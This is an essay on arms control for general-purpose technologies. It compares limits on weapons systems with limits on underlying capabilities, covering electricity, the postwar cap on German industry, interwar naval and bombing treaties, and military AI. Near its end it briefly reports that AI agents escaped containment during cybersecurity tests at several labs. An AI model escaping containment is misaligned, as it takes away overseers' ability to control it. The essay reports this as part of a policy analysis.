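# Arms control for general-purpose technologies: limiting weapons systems or limiting underlying capabilities, from electricity to military AI

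## What arms control can limit: uses, weapons, purposes, inputs and capabilities

Arms control is restraint that states agree to place on their own weapons. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) uses the term for agreements on the research, development, production, fielding or use of particular weapons, their features or their delivery vehicles. Many of these agreements are treaties, but states have also kept to unwritten understandings. Most cover a specific object, such as a battleship, a missile or a land mine. Arms control becomes difficult when a weapon relies on a technology that is used throughout the civilian economy and that an army can use to make many other things, as is now the case with artificial intelligence (AI). Governments that want to restrain AI's military use must decide whether to limit particular weapons or the underlying technology.

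Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in uncrewed systems, defines a drone swarm as multiple drones that collaborate toward shared objectives (Modern War Institute, 2020). According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), Ukraine already uses armed swarms, usually of three drones and sometimes of eight, and developers had tested groups of 25 and were preparing to test 100. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that around mid-2024 ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck with no human input into the final decision. Such a swarm is an autonomous weapon system, meaning that once activated it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

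A state that fears such swarms could seek to ban them, ban autonomous attack in general, or forbid only the use of swarms near civilians. It could seek to cap or ban all small armed drones, as Lamberth and Scharre suggest, because a "smart" drone and a "dumb" one look alike from outside. Or it could restrict the chips and AI models that make a swarm possible. Altmann and Suter (2023), in *Small and Very Small Armed Aircraft and Missiles*, rank the options that concern the weapon itself. They would start with a ban on weapons that attack without meaningful human control. If states refuse, they would fall back on a ban on autonomous swarms, then limits on swarms, then minimum sizes for armed drones, and finally caps on the number of small ones.

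None of these limits would be easy. A government could get around a ban on autonomy by changing a weapon's software as soon as inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre note that rules keeping indiscriminate weapons away from civilian areas have a poor wartime record. A ban on every small armed drone would cover many weapons that nobody meant to ban. On chips, The Decoder reports findings from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that a module for autonomous drone navigation costs $50 to $100 and is already in mass production. A swarm needs more than navigation, but parts this cheap are hard to control.

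### Dual-use and general-purpose technology

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications, as nearly all technologies do. Quarries use explosives, hunters use rifles, and a net for clearing debris from orbit could also disable a satellite. Knowing that a technology is dual-use is little help in predicting whether states can control it, since they have managed to limit many technologies that civilians also wanted.

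General-purpose technologies are much rarer than dual-use ones. Economists call a technology general-purpose if it is used across most of an economy, keeps improving and makes other inventions possible. The idea goes back to *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992), which attributed whole eras of growth to a few key technologies, including the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. A nuclear reactor is dual-use because it can power a city or supply a bomb program, but it is not general-purpose because few industries need one of their own.

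Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, point out that most technologies have the three traits of a general-purpose technology to some degree, and differ only in how much. They therefore had to choose a convention for dating the electrical and computer eras, and used the year in which each technology reached one percent of the median industry. Lists of general-purpose technologies also vary, and the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering. *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that AI meets all three of the usual criteria. Lamberth and Scharre liken AI to electricity for the same reason, and compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization."

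(The phrase "general-purpose AI" means something else. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* it refers to a model or system that can perform many kinds of task, as opposed to one built for a single job. It describes a product, where "general-purpose technology" describes a place in the economy.)

### From research to the battlefield

States have set limits at every stage of a weapon's life, from the research and materials that go into it, through its performance, production and storage, to its use in war.

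Arms control can act at the earliest stage through input controls, which restrict the materials or components a technology needs, such as enriched uranium or AI chips. Lamberth and Scharre's example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to keep the technology behind nuclear weapons from spreading. For advanced AI, the most tangible input is compute, the computing power used to train or run models, often counted in operations. The computation that produces a model is called a training run. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while a finished model needs far less compute to run, and anyone who obtains a copy can pass it on. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that compute works best as a point of control during training. Their advice is now somewhat dated, since the 2026 report finds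 that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training and from extra compute at the time of use.

States can also limit performance. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among exporting countries, calls for the greatest restraint in exporting rockets and drones that exceed 300 kilometers in range and 500 kilograms in payload. As Altmann and Suter note, this category includes space launchers and sounding rockets, which are not weapons. The limit depends on what a machine can do, whatever its purpose. Limits on performance and limits on inputs are both forms of capability control, which limits an underlying technology from which many systems can be made, either directly or through its performance or inputs.

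System control, the more familiar kind, limits a defined weapon or weapon platform. It can ban the weapon, as with anti-personnel land mines and cluster munitions, or cap the number, as the New START treaty did for American and Russian strategic nuclear arms until it expired in February 2026. A use rule applies at a later stage still, governing how a weapon or technology may be used without restricting possession. The 1907 Hague Convention, for instance, forbade the bombing of undefended cities but did not restrict the ownership of aircraft.

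A purpose criterion, which is not tied to any one of these stages, permits or forbids the same item depending on what it is held for. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas on rioters but forbids an army to use it on enemy soldiers.

### Where a system ends and a capability begins

The line between system and capability is a matter of degree. An airplane is a specific system compared with the combustion engine, but a capability compared with a bomber, because an air force can make bombers, scouts and transports from it. A practical test is how much a limit restricts besides the thing it was meant to address. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers restricts very little else, because it covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently and sets no ceiling on a laser's power. A ceiling on power would also have restricted lasers used in industry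 and medicine.

States sometimes deliberately limit more than the weapon that concerns them. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile when the real concern was the nuclear warhead, because missiles are easier to count than warheads. The proposal to ban all small armed drones follows the same logic. Such a ban would still limit a weapons system, but it comes close to limiting the underlying capability, because a civilian drone needs so little change to become an armed one. Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley, warns that open-source AI and light onboard processors can turn a photography drone into an autonomous weapon, and sees no practical way to stop the code from spreading once it is written. Kallenborn notes that the chipmaker Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 at once in 2018, with no military purpose.

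Even a definition that seemed clear can become open to dispute as technology changes. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a class of ground-launched missiles, including cruise missiles. Russia later argued that the ban covered American combat drones because they shared the characteristics of cruise missiles. The United States replied that drones, unlike missiles, return and can be flown again. The CNTR Monitor, a German review of arms-control research, concludes that states seldom choose technical definitions without a political motive.

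### What makes states want an agreement, and what makes one workable

Lamberth and Scharre divide the conditions for successful arms control into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and danger to political or strategic stability. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, but states have largely given up only the chemical ones because nuclear weapons have much more military value to the states that hold them. Fear of retaliation in kind keeps states that agree to a limit from breaking it. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

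This formula explains past cases better than it predicts new ones, because it depends on perceptions, which follow precedent as much as reason. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), the fuller study on which Lamberth and Scharre's article builds, concedes that it is not obvious why a laser that blinds is worse than a bullet that kills. States may also want an agreement for reasons that have little to do with horror. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that governments often pursue several of these in the same negotiation. A state has reason to want a limit on even an ordinary weapon if the limit hurts its rival more than itself.

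Feasibility depends on four things:

- Clarity. Everyone must know what the rule forbids. "No gas" is clear; "no AI" is not, since experts disagree about what counts as AI.
- Ability to comply. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the mutual restraint over cities collapsed.
- Verification, the means by which parties check that the others comply. It may involve inspectors, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, or only satellites and spies, as under the US-Soviet missile treaties of the 1970s.
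- The number of parties. Two superpowers could settle a good deal between themselves. A weapon that dozens of countries can build needs dozens of signatures.

Lamberth and Scharre find that total bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. They prefer simple rules, with the elaborate US-Soviet treaties as the main exception. Those treaties had only two parties and applied in peacetime.

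### The trade-off between transparency and security

Of the four conditions, verification most often conflicts with a state's own safety. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree not to arm, even though both could save money by doing so, because inspections reveal too much. Someone who visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack it. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain why agreements are rare, because inspectors could catch cheating.

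They set this out in a model with one state that might arm and another that watches it. A deal without inspections can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. G is what the arming state gains from having new weapons rather than being caught and punished, λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, k is the effort's cost, and δ discounts the future. The left side is what cheating puts at risk. S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. The cheating state stands to lose S if its effort succeeds, because the new weapons are then visible, or if it fails and the other side detects it, which has probability τ once the effort has failed. If λ is 10 percent, raising τ from 10 to 80 percent increases the weight on the punishment more than fourfold, from 0.19 to 0.82.

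Inspections raise τ, but they can also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war and worsen those of the inspected state. If that shift is large enough, the inspecting state does better by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned. For some rivals, then, no level of access is both enough to reassure one side and safe for the other. Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government no longer had banned weapons to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The obstruction sustained suspicion and contributed to the 2003 invasion.

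Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification and recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not technical findings. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic fights over verification are bitter only because the trade-off rules out inspections strict enough to satisfy the hawks. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role. According to the New Books Network's summary, her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or a period of unrest can make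 an agreement possible.

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the technology's distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. A missile silo is hard to mistake for anything else, but a fermenter, in Daley's example, may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low.

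Integration is how widely a technology is used in the armed forces and the civilian economy. The more integrated a technology is, the more inspectors learn about matters outside the agreement. A visit to a drone factory could reveal trade secrets and wartime production capacity along with any banned weapons.

A large AI computing cluster is easy to find because it fills a building and draws a lot of power. Its use is harder to establish, because the same chips may serve commercial products, permitted research and intelligence work. Daley writes that, to confirm a training run stayed below an agreed size, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training. The monitor could also use this information to work out how fast the country can mobilize its computing power and which sites support its national-security work.

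## Electricity: a technology that no arms treaty limited

Electricity changed warfare about as much as any invention of its century, and no arms-control treaty ever limited it. Most of the people who made the comparison between AI and electricity famous were not arguing about arms control, though comparing the two may sound like a prediction that AI will escape it too.

### Where the comparison came from

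The comparison between AI and electricity started as a remark about business. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, wrote in 2014 that "everything that we formerly electrified we will now cognitize." Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, drew the same parallel for farming, manufacturing and health care. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied it to war. He called AI an enabler, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile, a submarine or a tank, and asked which countries would gain. He reasoned that if civilian companies led the way, military uses would spread quickly and weaker states would catch up, but that the leaders would pull further ahead if the best military uses came out of defense laboratories or if computing costs shut out all but the richest. A July 2018 report from the Center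 for a New American Security (CNAS) contrasted AI with a nuclear device and a battleship, both of which arms control has dealt with.

Scharre criticizes the phrase "AI arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He cites Heather Roff's 2019 objection that the phrase misdescribes how countries are competing, and adds that "AI is not a weapon." He also applies a 1979 definition under which military spending grows by more than 10 percent a year in an arms race, compared with a normal 4 to 5 percent. AI research accounted for about $5 billion of the American defense budget in 2020, or 0.7 percent. In a later interview with Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 percent and called the contest an "adoption competition".

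The comparison with electricity supports Lamberth and Scharre's objection to a total ban. It also supports Scharre's observation that inspectors cannot easily count AI systems the way they count ships or ballistic missiles. Neither point rules out limits on a particular weapon or use, and Scharre's 2021 article ends by calling for joint declarations, codes of conduct and confidence-building measures. States closely monitor enriched uranium even though it is not a weapon, so the fact that AI is not a weapon is a weak argument against limiting it.

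### What electricity did to armies and navies

Few scholars had studied electricity's military history before Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of power* (2023). They argue that a general-purpose technology improves many military activities at once, whereas a new weapon improves one or two, and that the technology also makes the factories that supply the army more productive. Both effects take decades, because armed forces first have to train people and reorganize. Since most uses of the technology are civilian, armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry gain the most. Here Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz's suggestion that AI could narrow the gap between strong and weak.

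At the end of the nineteenth century, many people expected electric weapons. One publication predicted rays of destruction in 1896, and in 1911 *Technical World* magazine described a war of 1950 in which invisible currents would blow up ammunition magazines without warning. The rays never arrived, but militaries used electricity to power harbor searchlights, fire ships' guns, and carry orders by telephone and radio. The dreadnought, the battleship that made its predecessors obsolete, relied on electrical communications and range finders to aim its heavy guns from a central position at long range. A treaty drafted in 1896 to stop electrical warfare would probably have banned the rays but not radio.

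Ding and Dafoe date the start of practical electric power to the dynamo of 1866 and the transformer of 1886. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The Royal Navy had radios on its ships by 1900, and navies first used radio in war during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, when the Russians jammed Japanese transmissions. The Royal Navy's global radio network was still patchy in 1914, and the German air force did not fully equip itself with radio until 1938. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship.

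The indirect effects were just as large. During the First World War, the American government restricted civilian use of electricity in key industrial centers to keep war production going. During the Second World War, American factories, which had long been electrified, built over 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

To test their claim about civilian industry, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia. Russia's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans obtained detailed Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. General poverty or conservative officers might explain Russia's lag, so Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which appeared in the same years but had almost no civilian use. Russia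 kept up much better in submarines. Its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916–17, while British submarines sank 15 there over the war. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Russia relied on Germany for its submarines' diesel-electric engines. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge the limits of a single case.

### Why nobody negotiated a limit

Neither Ding and Dafoe nor Dumbacher (2025) mentions any attempt to limit electricity by treaty. Dumbacher's *The Path of Most Resistance* compares the controls that states have placed on different technologies. She finds binding agreements on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but none on automation, although armed forces have used it since the Second World War. She also finds that states coordinate their use of the radio spectrum through the International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865. They had a reason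 to coordinate because two transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other.

There are three possible reasons why no treaty limited electricity, and no failed negotiation to help choose between them. A limit may have been impossible to carry out, governments may have had nothing to gain from one, or it may have been impossible to separate military uses of electricity from civilian ones.

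A limit on generating capacity could have been measured, because power stations are large, stay in one place and have a rated output in kilowatts. Checking compliance would have been harder. Rivals would have had to open their power stations to one another, and a map of a country's electricity supply is also a list of targets. Allied planners in the Second World War put electricity among their highest bombing priorities. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting a country's security.

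It probably mattered more that countries had nothing to gain from a limit. Two navies that agree to build fewer battleships both save money, but two countries that agree to generate less electricity both become poorer. Britain would have given up a lead and Russia its chance of catching up, at a time when the Russian army was paying to train electrical engineers and subsidizing domestic manufacturers. Searchlights and telephones did not horrify anyone either. Dumbacher similarly argues that leaders feel little urgency to limit information technologies in general because their harms are hard to see and their uses many, especially if a limit would take away an advantage.

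Military electricity was also hard to separate from civilian electricity. The US Army at first ran its coastal forts on direct current while civilian utilities were moving to alternating current. Separate systems proved expensive, and after 1898 the army gradually adopted the commercial standard used in the towns around its forts. A treaty could have banned a specific application, such as the electric firing of guns, but it could not have limited the armed forces' supply of electricity without limiting everyone's.

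### The cap on German industry, 1946–47

The four governments that occupied Germany did eventually cap its electricity. At Potsdam in August 1945, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate Germany's capacity to make war while leaving its people able to support themselves. France joined them on the Allied Control Council, which governed Germany. On March 26, 1946, after eight months of work, the council approved a plan for the level of German industry. *A Year of Potsdam*, an account by the American military government (OMGUS), prints the plan in full and acknowledges the difficulty that nearly all industry supports people as well as modern war.

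The Allies sorted German industry into three groups. They prohibited the production of weapons, aircraft, seagoing ships and items of special military value, such as radio transmitters and primary aluminum. Synthetic gasoline and ball bearings would also be prohibited once Germany could pay to import them. The Allies capped industries that serve both war and peace, and left makers of furniture, glass, ceramics and bicycles free to grow. They expected the plan to reduce industry to about 50 or 55 percent of its 1938 level.

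The steel cap was a political compromise. Time reported that the Soviet Union had first proposed 3 million tons a year and Britain 12 million, and that they settled on 5.8 million. Electric power was the last figure to be agreed. Murphy (1946), the American political adviser in Germany, cabled Washington that the Soviet representative had agreed to 9 million kilowatts on March 8. According to the American account, the reason for this limit was military, since less generating capacity would make it hard for Germany to expand chemicals and electro-metallurgy, which both use a great deal of power. The Allies also cut the capacity to build large generators and transformers to 30 percent of the 1938 level.

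| | Prewar | Plan of March 1946, all Germany | Revision of August 1947, US and British zones only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 19.2 million tons produced (1936) | 7.5 million tons of capacity; 5.8 million tons a year of output | 10.7 million tons a year |
| Electric power | 15.2 million kW installed (1936) | 9.0 million kW | Almost no further removals; repair of existing stations |
| Machine tools | 645 million reichsmarks (1938) | 74 million | 170 million |
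| Private cars | 245,000 (1936) | 40,000 | 160,000 |

The occupiers enforced the plan themselves. They were to work out how much capacity Germany could keep, list the surplus plants, and dismantle them as reparations for the countries Germany had attacked. Disarmament was only part of the purpose. Murphy reported that General Clay, the American representative, said the plan was meant to allow early removals for reparations. Clay treated the steel limit and the elimination of certain industries as disarmament, but wanted the figures for light industry to change with circumstances.

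The 1946 plan lasted 17 months before two of the four occupiers, the United States and Britain, relaxed it. Their *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (1947) raised permitted steel output in their two zones alone to almost twice the old limit for the whole country. They aimed to restore industry there to roughly its 1936 level. They explained that the original plan's assumptions had failed, including the assumption that the four powers would run Germany as a single economy. They had calculated that the old steel limit could not support even the reduced economy of the 1946 plan, and they said Germany could not help Europe recover under such restrictions.

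The Allies relaxed the caps on general capacity first and largely kept the measures against plants built for war. Chemical capacity in the two zones was to return to about its 1936 level, but the Allies still intended to remove or destroy 40 to 50 percent of what existed, and more than three quarters of those removals were wartime explosives plants. The bans on making aluminum and magnesium also stayed, pending review.

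This episode weakens the idea that nobody could limit electricity. Officials chose a unit, agreed on a number and could enforce it. They capped military and civilian electricity together, which spared them from having to separate the two but harmed the civilian economy. Within two years the Americans and British judged the harm too great, although by then the quarrel with the Soviet Union had changed what they wanted from Germany. No sovereign government would have consented to such a cap, and even the victors, after an unconditional surrender, kept to it only briefly.

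### How far AI resembles electricity

AI is already used across much of the economy, as electricity came to be. The disputed part of the comparison is how fast AI will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect this to take decades because building products from a new method takes longer than inventing it, and changing how organizations work takes longer still. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around it. Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows the same timetable, its full military effects could take until around the 2050s to appear.

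Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20 percent for personal computers after three years. But they point out that a computer cost far more to try, and that the new AI users spent between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of their working hours on it. Those figures are now more than two years old. The Substack reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still differ in kind from earlier ones.

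For arms control, the relevant date is when a technology is first used dangerously, but much of this dispute is about when armies finish reorganizing around it. Radio was first used in war 16 years after Hertz's demonstration and took decades more to reach every service. Modern AI began with advances in the early 2010s, and Ukraine was using armed swarms by 2025, a similar interval. An army may need half a century to reorganize around a technology, but states that want to limit its first dangerous uses have much less time.

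Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose nonproliferation, meaning efforts to keep powerful AI in few hands. In a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, and they prefer defenses spread across society. But their original essay explicitly excludes military AI. Email filters and hardened infrastructure help against criminals, but they do less to reassure a state about what a rival army is building.

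AI is in some ways easier to control than electricity was. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they depend on a highly concentrated supply of chips. Electricity also involved some dependence on suppliers. Russia bought its high-voltage transformers abroad and could not replace them when war cut off imports. But many countries could generate their own power, while very few can train a leading AI model. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on AI that would match humans across most tasks, describes traditional arms control as a poor fit and suggests an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications. The small number of suppliers makes such a cartel more plausible for AI than it would be for a technology with thousands of power stations.

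Trained AI models are harder to confiscate than generators because they can be copied. The Allies could take a German generator apart and ship it to another country, leaving Germany with one fewer. A government that hands over a trained model may still have a copy, so a limit would have to apply before training or to the machines that run the model.

The largest difference is that some AI systems act on their own. Hayum's *Sovereign Agents* (2026), a CNAS report, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. Scharre warned in 2021 of a related danger in war, in which each side automates to keep up with the other until events move too fast for commanders to stop. Stock exchanges faced a version of this problem with high-speed trading, and regulators imposed automatic halts. States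 have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on the halts themselves. They may have a reason to agree that they never had with electricity, because a limit on systems that escape control would also protect the side that built them.

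## Warships, submarines and bombers: limits on what engines were built into, 1899 to 1936

States have never agreed to limit internal combustion engines, electricity or semiconductors, or even seriously considered it, according to Vaynman and Volpe (2023). For *Dual Use Deception*, they searched the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 for the technologies it limited. The Allies did cap German power stations, but they imposed that limit on a defeated country. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts few agreements on technologies that are widely integrated and hard to tell apart from civilian ones. Engines seem to fit that prediction, but Vaynman and Volpe don't count them as support because states had little to gain from limiting engines in the first place.

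Governments argued about the machines built around engines rather than the engines themselves. Lamberth and Scharre count more than 15 arms control meetings of the leading military powers between 1868 and 1938. The resulting treaties restricted which weapons a state could build or, for aircraft and submarines, how it could use them in war. None was meant to stop the spread of the engine or of chemistry.

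### Bombing from the air

At the first Hague Peace Conference, in 1899, Russia proposed a freeze on military and naval strength and a ban on dropping explosives from balloons. The delegates rejected the freeze and accepted the balloon ban in full session without debate. Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, attributes the difference to the balloon's limited usefulness as a weapon. Balloons drifted with the wind, and Royse found no record of anyone trying to drop bombs from one in the previous half century. When the Austrians floated explosives toward Venice in 1849, the wind blew some balloons back over Austrian lines.

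Captain Crozier, the American military delegate, told the conference that it had declined to limit artillery, powder and muskets because it wanted to protect their "efficacy", even if that meant more suffering. Russia wanted a permanent ban on bombing from the air. Crozier insisted on a five-year ban instead, because inventors might soon produce a craft that could be steered and aimed. Royse suspects that national advantage also played a part. The American government had given $50,000 to Samuel Langley, whose steam-driven model airplane had flown three quarters of a mile in 1896. Russia's attempt at a steerable airship had failed, while attempts elsewhere were succeeding.

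The adopted text, which the International Committee of the Red Cross reproduces as *Declaration (IV,1)* (1899), also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", a phrase broad enough to include airplanes. But the ban applied only to wars between parties and lapsed as soon as a non-party joined the fighting.

By the second Hague conference, in 1907, airships could be steered and the Wright brothers had flown. According to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), France, Germany and Russia, which had air fleets or were building them, refused to renew the ban, while Britain and the United States, which had almost none, agreed. In all, 27 of the 44 states present adopted a new declaration, to last until the close of a third peace conference. That conference never met, so the declaration is formally still in force, and both the United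 States and China are parties. It has never restrained anyone, and in May 1942 the American War Department announced that it "is not binding and will not be observed."

The states that wanted to keep their bombers instead offered a rule on how to use them. At France's suggestion, the conference extended Article 25 of the Hague rules on land warfare, which banned attacks on undefended towns, to cover attacks "by any means whatsoever". The ban made sense for an army, which has no need to shell a town it can march into unopposed, but an airplane cannot occupy a town. It was also unclear whether a city far behind the front counted as defended if it had troops, guns and arms factories but could not stop a bomber. Counting a few guns as a defense would expose nearly every large city to attack, while counting only an effective defense would protect arms factories that no air force would agree to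 spare. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the problem to the negotiators' failure to foresee how weak air defenses would be.

An Italian airman dropped bombs near Tripoli in 1911, during Italy's war with Turkey. *Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey* notes that the balloon declaration bound neither country, although both had signed the convention that contained Article 25. During the First World War, German air raids killed at least 1,284 people in Britain, and Allied raids killed 746 German civilians.

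In 1922–23, jurists and officers from six countries drafted new rules that dropped the word "undefended" and allowed aircraft to attack only military objectives, such as troops, arms factories and supply lines. They rejected a complete ban because no state would risk "fettering its own liberty of action" when an enemy might not be bound. Governments never turned the draft into a treaty. Germany held back from bombing British cities early in the Second World War, which Lamberth and Scharre attribute to Hitler's fear of retaliation and not to the law. That restraint ended in August 1940, after stray bombs hit London.

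Balloons eventually became weapons, and they were as inaccurate as Crozier had said. From November 1944 Japan launched about 9,000 of them against North America. Only one caused deaths, killing a pregnant woman and five Sunday school students at a picnic in Oregon. In 2025 Ukraine sent balloons with satellite-guided triggers against Russian oil refineries. The declaration did not prohibit this because neither country is a party to it.

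### Submarines and merchant ships

Britain had reason to dislike submarines long before they worked well. In 1805 the American inventor Robert Fulton blew up a brig in front of William Pitt, the prime minister, to demonstrate underwater attack. Earl St. Vincent, an admiral, called Pitt a fool for encouraging a kind of war that Britain, which ruled the seas, did not want and that could end its command of them. J. O. Fisher, an American naval captain, tells this story in the introduction to Royse's book and adds that submarines nearly ended that command in the First World War. After the war, Britain wanted to outlaw submarines.

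Other powers wanted to keep their submarines, so states tried to regulate their use. Maritime law already required a warship to order an enemy merchant ship to stop, search it, and bring the people on board to safety before sinking it. A cruiser could do this at little risk, but a submarine had to surface, giving up the concealment that made it dangerous, and wait while the crew got off. It had no room to take them aboard. An article in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings* of January 1932 remarked that a submarine "isn't even a safe place for its own personnel." According to the article, the average submarine was also too slow and too lightly armed on the surface to frighten many merchant captains, especially if they had guns of their own, and its main weapon was a torpedo fired without warning.

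Early in the First World War, Germany tried to follow the rules, and its submarines proved vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships. On February 4, 1915, the German government announced that from February 18 it would destroy every enemy merchant ship found around the British Isles, even where it could not save the crew and passengers. It presented the campaign as retaliation for British violations of the law.

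After the war, governments restated the old rule in a 1922 treaty on submarines and poison gas, but it never came into force. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 then held submarines to the same rules as surface ships, and specified that lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was fit and land or another ship was near. As *Submarine and Place of Safety* explains, this article had no expiry date, so it stayed in force when the rest of the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. The signatories repeated it word for word in a protocol of November 1936 that other countries could join. Germany joined, and lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* lists 53 parties.

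A German submarine sank the British liner Athenia without warning on the day Britain entered the Second World War. According to Thomas Sanger's account of the sinking, the captain said he had mistaken the liner for an armed merchant cruiser, a lawful target. He sank two more British merchant ships on the same patrol and followed the protocol carefully both times. Germany then abandoned the rules step by step. The United States dropped them on its first day of war, according to *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study of interwar arms agreements. Naval officers in both countries had been the protocol's strongest opponents.

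### The Washington and London naval treaties

The naval treaties worked better. After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were heading into a race to build battleships that Britain and Japan could not easily afford and that American voters did not want to pay for. They met France and Italy in Washington in November 1921, and the five countries signed a treaty the following February. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in the series Foreign Relations of the United States, capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships, which included battleships and battle cruisers. It capped aircraft carriers separately.

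| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The treaty also listed by name the ships each country could keep: 18 for the United States, 22 for the British Empire and 10 for Japan. Navies had to dispose of most of the rest by sinking them, breaking them up or turning them into targets. Within six months, they had to remove each surplus ship's guns, ammunition, range finders and radio, along with either its side armor or its engines. With a few exceptions, the signatories could not start a new capital ship for ten years. The London treaty of 1930, *International Treaty for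 the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the pause through 1936.

Japan accepted the smaller number in return for limits on the American fleet and on new Pacific bases. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, saw that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet. The three Pacific powers agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their islands, including the Philippines. Arms Control Wonk (2012) quotes the historian Arthur Tiedemann's judgment that this agreement gave Japan "unchallengeable control in East Asian waters", while Japan's inferior numbers kept the eastern Pacific safe for the United States.

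The treaty did not limit speed or engine power, and it barely restricted civilian shipping. But Fisher pointed out that if every navy sank its warships, the country with the most merchant ships could arm them and rule the sea. The negotiators addressed this problem in one article, which barred owners from preparing merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by strengthening their decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches.

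#### Watching compliance without inspectors

None of the naval treaties provided for inspectors, and the 1968 study found no sign that the negotiators had considered them. Navies relied on published information and on their attachés, officers posted to embassies abroad. Mark Munson, an American naval officer, writes that attachés in Tokyo drew heavily on newspapers, speeches and the Japanese navy's professional journals.

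The treaty helped them by requiring each government to report when it laid a ship's keel, the ship's displacement and its length, beam (width) and draft (depth in the water). A ship displaces its own weight of water, so anyone with these figures could check the tonnage:

displacement in tons ≈ length × beam × draft × fullness ÷ 35

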